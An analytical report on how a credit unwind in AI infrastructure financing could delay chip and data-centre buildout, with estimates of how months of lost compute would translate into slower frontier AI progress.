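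It is unclear how much banks have lent in this indirect way. Their credit commitments to other financial institutions of all kinds passed $2.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks*, 2026). Several officials at the October meeting worried that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure" through such lenders. A Boston Fed study also found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade while outsiders could still see little of that market (Volkova, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*, 2026).

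Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". If investors know that one fund in ten holds bad loans but can't tell which, they may pull money from all ten. The nine sound funds would then have to cut their lending too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the layers of leases and vehicles in AI finance redistribute risk without reducing it, according to Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*.

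The largest losses might come from falling share prices rather than bad loans. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a stock-market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could erase about $20 trillion of American household wealth, according to Particle News. Losing half of the $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing would cost lenders $550 billion, less than 3% as much. But a dollar lost on a loan can do more damage than a dollar lost on a share, because a fund that has borrowed to make its loans may have to sell them and push down prices for everyone else, whereas someone who owns shares outright just becomes poorer.

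### How regulators are testing for it

The most quoted sign of official concern is a New York Fed survey from September and October 2026. Staff asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 20 of them (87%) named AI. The share had been 50% in the spring and, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), 30% in autumn 2025.

The rise is striking, but the survey doesn't measure how likely a crash is. In the spring version, respondents named the shocks that would do the most harm "if realized", so someone who thought an AI crash very unlikely could still have named it. The sample is also tiny, and respondents meant different things by AI. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), some worried about cyberattacks or share prices and others about complicated financing.

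The Fed's annual stress test, which checks whether large banks could survive a severe recession, is a better tool. EconoTimes reports that it covers the banks' AI exposures. But insurers and funds hold many of the riskier slices of the debt, and the test captures their exposure only through their loans from banks. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, had called for such work in August, arguing that the Fed needed better data on who holds the debt and better models of how losses would spread.

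Other official bodies have warned of a fall. The Bank of England and the IMF have flagged stretched technology valuations, and the BIS thinks a sudden loss of funding could lead to a long slump. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* raises concerns about both a disorderly fall in asset prices and long-term structural changes that would outlast one.

### Would the strong companies hold?

Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, asked in August whether AI was becoming "another too big to fail" (quoted in The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). He was troubled by financing that ties together data centres, energy providers and their backers. AI spending has also become a large part of American growth, so a sudden slowdown could hurt people who own no technology shares (The Next Web, *The Fed can't agree on how worried to be*).

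Others are much calmer. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, who follows technology companies at the Dutch bank ING, told DW he saw no "systemic industry-wide risk" in the links between AI companies. He and Tan both pointed to the strong finances of the central companies, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. John Williams of the New York Fed has sounded less worried than Schmid. Slok offers some support to each side. He finds that housing investment reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005, more than twice the data-centre buildout's share so far, but that the buildout has been growing faster than housing did before the financial crisis.

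Both sides accept that the companies are closely linked, and that the largest would absorb some of the losses if weaker ones failed. They disagree about whether the largest would still be strong by then. Slijkerman assumes they would, partly because he thinks demand for AI is genuine. Schmid's worry makes more sense if the same fall in demand that ruins a neocloud also hurts the company backing it.

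The calm view is more convincing for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which earn large profits outside AI, than for Nvidia, which earns nearly everything from it. Even Nvidia has enough cash to survive the failure of several neoclouds. A repeat of 2008, with large banks close to collapse, therefore looks unlikely at level 1 or 2.

But a company can stay financially strong by building less. If the five largest hyperscalers cut their projected $800 billion of annual spending by a quarter, they would save $200 billion a year and probably please their bondholders. That cut would equal nearly 60% of the upper bound on what weaker companies borrowed for computing in 2026 up to October. Even if Slijkerman is right that the financial system is safe, the labs could end up with far less compute than they planned.

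## What would happen to chips and data centres

A credit unwind would have little effect on the compute companies have already installed, and a much larger one on the compute they plan to add. A working data centre usually keeps running when its owner goes bankrupt, but one that loses its funding before construction starts may never be built. Planned additions matter more than usual in AI because the industry expects to more than double its total compute within a year.

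### Why bankrupt owners keep their chips running

The purchase price of a chip is gone whatever its owner does next, so the chip is worth running as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. Matsuoka assumes that an H100 draws 700 watts, that cooling and other overheads add 30%, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that operations cost 25 cents an hour. The running cost is therefore

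0.7 × 1.3 × $0.08 + $0.25 = $0.32 an hour

Neoclouds were renting out H100s for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. Rents would have to fall by 88% before an owner would save money by switching one off. In the earlier example of a $1 billion chip loan, a drop of just over 15% left the borrower unable to pay its lenders in full. So over a very wide range of rents, the owner would be bankrupt but the chips would still be in use.

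Where electricity is scarce, an owner might retire an H100 sooner to free up power for a more efficient chip. Matsuoka calculates that Nvidia's new Rubin chips deliver about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt. But the owner needs money for the replacement, so a shortage of credit would tend to keep old chips in service.

Bitcoin mining went through a similar downturn in 2022. The price of bitcoin fell by nearly two-thirds and several large miners failed, yet the network's total computing power rose by roughly 40%, largely because machines that miners had ordered during the boom kept arriving. Core Scientific, one of the largest miners, filed for bankruptcy that December. It kept mining throughout and left bankruptcy in January 2024.

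There were exceptions. In January 2023 Core Scientific switched off about 37,000 machines belonging to Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender that was disputing its electricity charges. Two subsidiaries of another miner, Iris Energy, owed about $108 million on machines that earned roughly $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million a month. Iris unplugged the machines and kept the sites, which left the lender with a claim on thousands of computers and nowhere to run them. CoreWeave's lenders should be better protected, because their collateral includes data-centre leases as well as chips.

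The bitcoin network pays whoever is mining, but an AI chip needs a customer to earn money. AI chips are therefore more likely to sit idle for a few weeks between tenants, which makes the comparison too favourable to AI in this respect.

### How much later the compute would arrive

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and plans to add 120 over the next year. If a credit unwind removes a quarter of the additions, the total reaches 190 instead of 220. The delay is the time it would take to grow from 190 to 220 at the planned rate:

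delay in years = ln(planned total ÷ actual total) ÷ ln(planned growth factor)

Suppose installed AI compute starts the year at 100 units and would normally grow by a factor of 2.2, to 220. Losing a quarter of the year's additions would leave 190 units, a delay of about two months. Losing three-quarters would leave 130 units, a delay of about eight months. Adding nothing all year would cause a delay of exactly a year.

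Recent growth has been somewhat faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reported in its *Data Insights* series in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If capacity is 100 units now, it was about 38.5 a year earlier, and the industry added 61.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, the industry would add about 154 units over the next year, for a total of 254.

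The share of the 154 that would disappear depends on how far the unwind spreads:

| Case | Planned additions lost | Compute after a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, with other buyers taking half the released chips | 10% | 239 | 0.8 months |
| Level 1, with nobody replacing the weak borrowers | 20% | 223 | 1.7 months |
| Level 2, with only the five hyperscalers still buying | 29% | 209 | 2.5 months |
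| Level 3, with chip spending down a quarter on the year before | 55% | 169 | 5.3 months |
| Level 3, with chip spending down by half | 70% | 146 | 7.1 months |

The 20% for level 1 is the rough guess for how much of the buildout weak companies fund by borrowing. For level 2, the table uses ownership as a stand-in for funding. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which leaves 29% for everyone else. That could be too high, because it includes Chinese companies that don't rely on American lenders, or too low, because hyperscalers might cancel capacity they were building for labs that could no longer pay.

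Level 3 looks bad mainly because the plans are so ambitious. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the world cut its spending on chips by a quarter, it would still add about 12% more compute than the year before (0.75 × 1.49 = 1.12). But to add 2.5 times as much, as the trend implies, it would have to raise spending by about two-thirds.

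Expensive memory could lengthen the delay. Matsuoka expects performance per dollar to improve by only 10% a year if the memory shortage persists. At that rate, cutting spending by a quarter would cause a delay of nearly seven months instead of five. A second year in which the industry added only 45% of what it had planned would extend a five-month delay to about eight months.

These results assume that growth would otherwise have continued at 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin went on sale.

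Even a delay of under two months would mean a lot less hardware in the meantime. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the largest AI data centres, more than 60 of them including some under construction, have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of around 44 million. A fifth of the next year's additions would then be equivalent to about 14 million H100s, nine times the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre.

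### Why the shortfall would come late

The year in the model starts when deliveries fall, which could be well after lenders stop lending. How long after depends on which stage of a project loses its money:

| What loses funding | When the missing compute would show up |
|---|---|
| Chips not yet ordered, for a finished building | Six months to a year later |
| A data centre that nobody has started | About two years later |
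| A chip or memory factory that nobody has started | Three years later or more |

An advanced chip spends roughly three or four months in the factory, and then manufacturers package it with memory, test it and build it into a rack. Installing and connecting the racks takes longer still. When Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's compute, it allows for a lag between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. Delayed draw term loans lengthen the gap, since a neocloud that signed one before the unwind can usually keep drawing on it as chips arrive.

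Buildings take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre typically takes 2.1 years to build, although its *AI data centers* finds that some of the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Meta's Hyperion should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Its lenders have already provided their money, and Meta buys the chips itself, so Hyperion probably wouldn't be affected much if lending stopped in 2027.

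A half-built campus is worth finishing if its value once complete exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose AI prices fall and a finished 1 GW campus, which costs $41 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark, is worth only $33 billion. Nobody would start one. But if the building and power, which cost $13 billion, are already in place, equipping the campus costs another $28 billion, so a new owner could pay up to $5 billion for the site and finish it. The original owner and its lenders would lose at least $8 billion, and the compute would still arrive, perhaps six months late because of negotiations over the price.

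An unfinished data centre is more likely to be rescued if it has a grid connection. In crowded areas developers wait years for one, and a buyer who takes over a site can often take over its connection too. Projects still waiting for a connection are more vulnerable, because a developer that stops paying deposits can lose its place in the queue. If a utility loses enough of these customers, it might postpone the power plant it was planning for them, and the plant would still be behind schedule if credit returned a year later.

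### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders

Cancelled orders would reach Nvidia before they reach chip and memory factories, and Nvidia owes its suppliers this money whether or not its own customers buy. 정 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* that Nvidia's commitments in August were mainly long-term contracts for memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together at $540 billion. The $150 billion difference roughly equals its guarantees and cloud backstops combined.

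Nvidia sized these orders for growth, so it could be left with more supplies than it needs even if its sales just stayed flat. Its forecasts imply sales of around $740 billion next year. At a gross margin of 73%, those products would cost about $200 billion to make. If sales stayed at the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia would need only about $117 billion of supplies. Assuming it has ordered enough to meet the forecast, it would have some $80 billion of components and manufacturing that it couldn't use that year.

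Nvidia could afford that. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, so pausing buybacks and dividends for about three quarters would cover the cost. It could also store components, pay suppliers to cancel orders, or ask them to deliver later. In 2022, when demand for its gaming chips collapsed, Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory, and its sales reached a new record within a year. But the sums are much larger now, and memory bought for one generation of chips may not suit the next.

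Nvidia's purchase commitments protect its suppliers when customers cancel orders. A memory maker with a firm contract still gets paid if three neoclouds cancel, at least until Nvidia asks to renegotiate. After that, suppliers' options vary a lot.

TSMC took 75% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and AI companies still wanted more advanced chips and packaging than the industry could make, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (Voltgrid News, 2026). If Nvidia cut its orders a little, other AI chip designers would take the freed capacity. Broadcom, for example, which makes Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. If all AI chip designers cut their orders, TSMC could sell some of its advanced production to makers of phone and laptop chips, but it would have much less use for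 the equipment that packages AI chips with memory.

Memory makers could adapt more easily. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, made from stacked layers of ordinary memory chips, and the three suppliers have moved most of their production towards it and other server products. Contract prices for conventional memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka. Phone and computer makers would buy more at a lower price, so a memory maker could switch some production back to conventional memory.

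Lower memory prices would help AI. Memory makes up 40% to 50% of the component cost of an AI chip, so if its price halved, the components would cost 20% to 25% less, and buyers who still had money could get more compute for it. Nvidia's long-term contracts may limit how quickly it benefits.

Smaller suppliers are the most exposed. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia's billion-dollar deals with six companies that make substrates (the bases chips sit on) and optical parts, or package and test chips. The extra output is due from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia (2026) announced further agreements in November with companies including Amkor, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. If Nvidia had to save cash, it could stop supporting its suppliers and its customers in the same quarter.

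### How a short unwind could cause a long shortage

When orders fall, manufacturers postpone new factories, which limits supply even after orders recover. Memory makers did this in the slump of 2022 and 2023. SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron also made deep cuts. Those cuts are probably one reason they had so little spare capacity when AI demand surged.

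Suppose memory makers plan to raise output from 100 units to 160 by 2029, but credit dries up in 2027 and they postpone half of the expansion. Even if every neocloud can borrow again by mid-2028, factories can make only 130 units in 2029, so chipmakers get 19% less memory than planned. More credit can't fix the shortfall until the postponed factories open, perhaps in 2030 or 2031. The effect on supply would look mild in 2027, because factories already under construction would still be opening, and would get worse after the credit crisis had apparently ended.

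This depends on manufacturers believing the slump will last. Matsuoka reports that new memory factories will bring meaningful extra capacity only in 2027 and 2028, and that SK hynix's leaders have warned of shortages until 2030. A manufacturer that expects four more years of shortage has little reason to stop building just because CoreWeave can't sell a bond, so level 1 probably wouldn't change factory plans. Manufacturers would find it much harder to ignore hyperscalers cutting their orders at level 3.

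### Who would get the chips

Secured lenders have the first claim on a failed neocloud's chips. They would usually rather find a new operator for the whole data centre than sell the machines separately, because separate sales can bring in very little. In early 2023 Core Scientific gave one of its lenders 27,403 mining machines to settle a $38.6 million debt, or about $1,400 per machine. New machines had sold for several times that at the peak of the market.

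The mining machines lost most of their value, but the sites did much better because buildings with large power supplies had become scarce. After its bankruptcy, Core Scientific began converting its sites for AI and leasing them to CoreWeave, which agreed in 2025 to buy the whole company for about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer as too low. Iris Energy has also since filled some of its old mining sites with AI chips.

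Guarantors might end up with compute whether they want it or not. If Nvidia has to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, it gets that capacity and could use it for its own research or rent it to someone else. Google has a strong reason to keep Anthropic in the buildings whose rent it has guaranteed, or to use them itself.

If a lab like OpenAI stopped paying for the computing capacity it rents, most of the chips would stay with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and its other cloud providers, which would try to rent them to other customers rather than sell them.

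Labs with money are the most likely tenants. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, shows that a whole site can pass to another company without closing. SpaceXAI built it to train its own models but has since leased the entire site, with roughly 300 MW and more than 200,000 chips, to its competitor Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka. That is at most $8.60 per chip per hour, well above the rent for an H100, though the site also contains newer chips. In 2026 a lab was evidently willing to pay a lot for a large cluster that was already running.

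Foreign buyers could rent the chips where they are, buy the company that owns them, or ship the servers abroad if export rules allow. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Most of what came up for sale would therefore be in America. Shipping servers means giving up the power connection, which may be the most valuable part of the site, so renting in place makes more sense for most buyers.

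### When rents would fall

A bankruptcy alone shouldn't change rents much. If a neocloud fails and its customers stay, the same chips serve the same users under a new owner. Rents could rise after about six months because fewer new chips would be arriving. This is likely if lenders get nervous while demand for AI keeps growing.

Rents fall when users give up chips. Suppose labs that lose money use 20% of all rented compute and have to stop. To keep all the chips rented, the other customers' use must rise from 80% to 100% of the original total. If a 1% lower price raises their use by about 1%, rents need to fall by 20%. If customers are half as responsive, rents need to fall by 36%. Either drop would ruin the neocloud with the $1 billion loan. So at level 2, bankruptcies among labs could cause more bankruptcies among neoclouds, even though hardly any chips would stop working.

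Customers who can start quickly and sign short contracts would benefit first. These include startups, universities and companies adapting free-to-download models, and they would mostly get older chips. Matsuoka estimates that a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs about ten H100s just to hold it in memory, compared with three of Nvidia's newer GB300s, so cheap H100s would be more useful for running small and medium-sized models than large ones. A frontier lab wants tens of thousands of recent chips in one place, and it would outbid a university for those.

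If lenders later recovered but fewer new chips had arrived, rents would rise again. Anyone who had signed a two-year contract during the slump would keep paying the lower rate until it expired.

### Could buyers with cash take everything?

Optimists argue that a credit unwind would change who owns the chips and data centres but little else, because buyers with cash are always waiting for chips. There is good evidence for this in 2026. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in mid-November, and Epoch AI thinks a compute crunch is likely if current trends continue, particularly for AI agents that work through long documents.

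The argument mostly holds for chips that are already running. If every CoreWeave customer left at once, new customers would have to pay $3.66 billion a quarter to match the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold every year. At that rate, Anthropic's quarterly spending rises by $3.66 billion in under three months. If CoreWeave failed, one fast-growing lab could therefore rent its capacity in place of the new capacity the lab would have rented elsewhere.

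OpenAI would be much harder to replace. It spent about $21 billion in the third quarter. Not all of that was for compute, but the total is more than twice Anthropic's bill. Its failure might also make investors less willing to fund any other lab.

New chips are a bigger problem because somebody has to pay the full price. The weak companies account for a fifth of the buildout, or around $235 billion in 2026. The hyperscalers have no spare cash flow, so they would have to borrow nearly all of that to replace the orders. Their AI bond sales would rise from about $305 billion to $540 billion in a year when bond investors were already worried about AI. Since going public, Anthropic has in theory had almost enough cash to cover the $235 billion. But it has much larger contracts of its own to pay for, and spending everything on replacing other companies' orders would be reckless.

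The hyperscalers don't need to replace every dollar, though. If factories can't make enough chips for everyone, then when weak borrowers drop out, some of their chips will go to buyers who were already waiting with the money to pay for them. The lower level 1 estimate in the table, in which half the released chips go to other buyers, is therefore reasonable, and the true share could be higher. Buyers will also need powered buildings for the chips, which they could get by taking over the failed companies' leases.

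The unsold Nvidia servers reported in early December 2026 weaken this argument, because a cancelled order has no ready buyer if the queue is gone. The argument fails at level 3, when the hyperscalers themselves are cancelling orders, because no other group of buyers is big enough to replace them.

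## How much frontier AI would slow

A five-month delay in compute could delay AI progress by less than five months, because a lab can move its existing chips between jobs and better methods get more out of the same hardware. The effect also depends on which labs lose compute, since frontier AI keeps advancing as long as one lab can advance it.

### What labs use compute for

A frontier lab uses compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The model then practises tasks such as coding through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the training software rewards good results. Most experiments are smaller runs that test an idea, such as a new way to filter data, before the lab uses it in an expensive run.

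Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an illustrative lab that uses 64% of its compute for training and experiments to make models more capable, and 19% to serve customers. Most of the rest is used for safety research and misuse filters or sits idle.

If this lab lost 10% of its compute, it could protect its research by roughly halving the compute it uses to serve customers, for example with tighter usage limits or smaller models. If it lost 20%, even cutting off every customer wouldn't quite free enough compute to keep research whole.

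A lab can shift chips from serving users to research only if it has plenty of money, because users bring in revenue and experiments don't. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's users paid it $2.2 billion more than it cost to serve them, before marketing and office costs. That was enough to cover about a quarter of its research budget. A lab that is short of chips should therefore serve fewer users, while a lab that is short of cash has to keep its users and cut research.

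A lab might still be able to train its flagship model after such a cut. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, which OpenAI could have paid out of one quarter's surplus. But OpenAI would have had little left for the experiments that make a run worthwhile.

### Which labs could keep paying

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies with large advertising profits. Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and was setting up a business to rent compute to others, according to Matsuoka. SpaceXAI also has spare capacity. It leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic and has signed leases with Google and the startup Reflection AI.

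Anthropic has no parent company, but its sales roughly cover its costs and it raised more than $100 billion in November. OpenAI is the most exposed because investors fund about half its spending.

| Lab | Main source of money | If unprofitable labs lose funding (level 2) | If hyperscalers also cut back (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Could take over chips that others give up | Competes with Google's cloud customers for fewer new chips |
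| Meta | Advertising | Could take over chips that others give up | Depends on how much Meta cuts |
| Anthropic | Customers and cash from its share sale | Could rent more, if its customers keep paying | Gets less new capacity from Google and Amazon |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors, about half each | Has to cut research sharply | Has to cut research sharply |

Level 1, in which only weak borrowers lose access to credit, could even help the leading labs. They would lose some planned capacity at neoclouds but could outbid smaller customers for what remained.

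### Multiplying compute by algorithms

Researchers often combine hardware and methods into a single quantity:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a lab doubles its chips and improves its algorithms so that they need a third of the computation to reach the same result, it has six times the effective compute. Algorithmic improvements here include better data, training methods and model designs.

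Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If the world's compute grows 2.54-fold over the next year, as the trend implies, effective compute grows about 8.9-fold. In the milder version of level 3, where chip spending falls by a quarter, compute grows only 1.69-fold. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 5.9-fold. The delay would be

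ln(8.9 ÷ 5.9) ÷ ln(8.9) ≈ 0.19 years

or a little over two months, although the compute itself would be more than five months late. Each month of compute delay would cost 0.43 months of progress.

The 3.5 figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, each month of compute delay would set progress back by 0.6 months. Patel and Han think their small tests understate the value of work on model design, because its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible. If so, a lab that can't afford larger runs benefits less from that work.

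### If better algorithms need compute too

The calculation above assumes that researchers would find improvements just as fast with fewer chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, experiments are the only thing that limits algorithmic progress, and ideas can get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while this gives

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of compute for experiments

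where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A lab needs ever more experiments to keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. If the growth of its compute halves, algorithmic progress halves as well, and so does progress overall. A five-month delay in compute becomes a five-month delay in AI.

One measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

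Whitfill and colleagues applied OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the years of slower compute growth.

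To check the theory, the paper compares different sizes of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. The gains seemed to level off at the top, and the paper calls the evidence limited. Because the algorithms are fixed, the comparison also doesn't test whether they stop improving without more experiments, which is the assumption that matters most for a credit unwind.

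The dates are probably too late, since progress has sped up and OpenAI has raised its spending plans. The delays are also far longer than a short unwind would cause, because compute growth in the model never recovers. The earlier METR paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow progress "somewhat" and labs would partly make up for it by working harder on algorithms.

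A middle position is that research slows when compute falls, but by a smaller proportion. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule, since √3.5 is about 1.87. Under that rule, a lab with two-thirds of its planned compute would work at √0.67, or 82%, of its planned speed. In the milder version of level 3, the research delay after a year would be 2.9 months, or 0.55 months for each month of compute delay. The lab would lose more than another month each year it stayed that far short of its plan.

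Some algorithms also give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A lab limited to the smaller size might never discover the larger gain. Davidson thinks the overall effect is small, because labs probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, over much smaller increases in scale.

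### Why a six-week delay costs only days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model estimates this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but still a small fraction of the six weeks.

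Compute still matters. Anthropic keeps all its chips and can use them for experiments during those six weeks, so the run will start with better methods than it would have had in December. The staff and the current models keep working too. Anthropic loses only some weeks of the next model's help with research. A lab that can't afford its chips loses both the run and the experiments, and won't get either back six weeks later.

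The same group's other estimates show how much more a lasting restriction does:

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping with research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Each new model waits 60–90 days | About 2 months until the same point |
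| Labs may spend only 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The last row, from Larsen and Dean, is the closest to a credit unwind because it permanently takes compute away from research. For their illustrative lab, research's share of compute would fall from 64% to 15%. Under the square-root rule, research would run at about 48% of its normal speed, so a year's work would take about two years. That roughly matches their estimate for an explosion that would otherwise be about a year away.

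But a 15% cap is much harsher than any of the unwinds considered here. Even if hyperscalers halved their chip spending, the world would end the year with 46% more compute than it started with.

### Does progress depend less on compute now?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), gives figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026), analyses the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

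The world's compute didn't start growing seven times as fast in February, which could mean that better methods now drive progress and that a chip shortage would do less harm than it once would have. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply the research and compute it had accumulated. On this account, the jump happened once and needed a lot of chips.

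Loss is also a poor measure of what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from RL, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models had become far more useful. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

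METR itself found that two broader capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's prediction loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use long answers, which a measure of raw prediction wouldn't capture.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that the growth of training compute hadn't sped up, which counts against the view that extra research effort is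 nearly useless without extra compute. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will limit the speed-up later, perhaps at several times today's pace.

If the pace of progress has doubled while compute has kept growing at the same rate, compute's direct share of progress falls from 43% to 21%. A one-month delay in compute would set progress back by only 0.21 months, provided that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the missing chips.

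Recent speedups in AI progress may well have needed more chips. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came with reasoning models, which labs train with large-scale RL, and Anthropic's could reflect the same change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with heavier use of RL and with models using more compute to answer each question. This kind of progress depends on chips, even though it doesn't show up as larger pretraining runs.

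In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to their model. A compute slowdown then has less effect if labour keeps growing quickly. But if AI agents supply that labour, a lab short of compute can run fewer of them, although more efficient agents would make up for some of the loss.

### Months of delay at each level

No published study estimates what a credit unwind would do to frontier AI. The ranges below are new, rough estimates calculated from the figures above.

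The calculation has three steps. The first takes the compute delay from the estimates for chips and data centres, a year after deliveries start to fall short. The second is a guess at the share of that delay that reaches research at the leading labs. At level 1 the share could be anything from none to all, because rich labs can outbid others for chips. At level 2 the calculation assumes half to all, since OpenAI would lose compute but its competitors could pick some of it up. At level 3 it assumes all.

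The last step turns a delay in compute into a delay in AI:

| Assumption about algorithms | Progress lost per month of compute delay |
|---|---|
| They need no extra compute, and overall progress has doubled as at Anthropic | 0.21 months |
| They need no extra compute and improve 3.5-fold a year | 0.43 months |
| Research speed follows the square root of compute | 0.55 months |
| They depend entirely on compute for experiments | 1 month |

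The low estimates use 0.21 and the high ones use 1. The middle estimates use 0.55 and the midpoints of the other ranges.

| Level | Compute delay | Share reaching leading labs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weak borrowers lose credit | 0.8–1.7 months | 0–100% | None | 0.3 months | 1.7 months |
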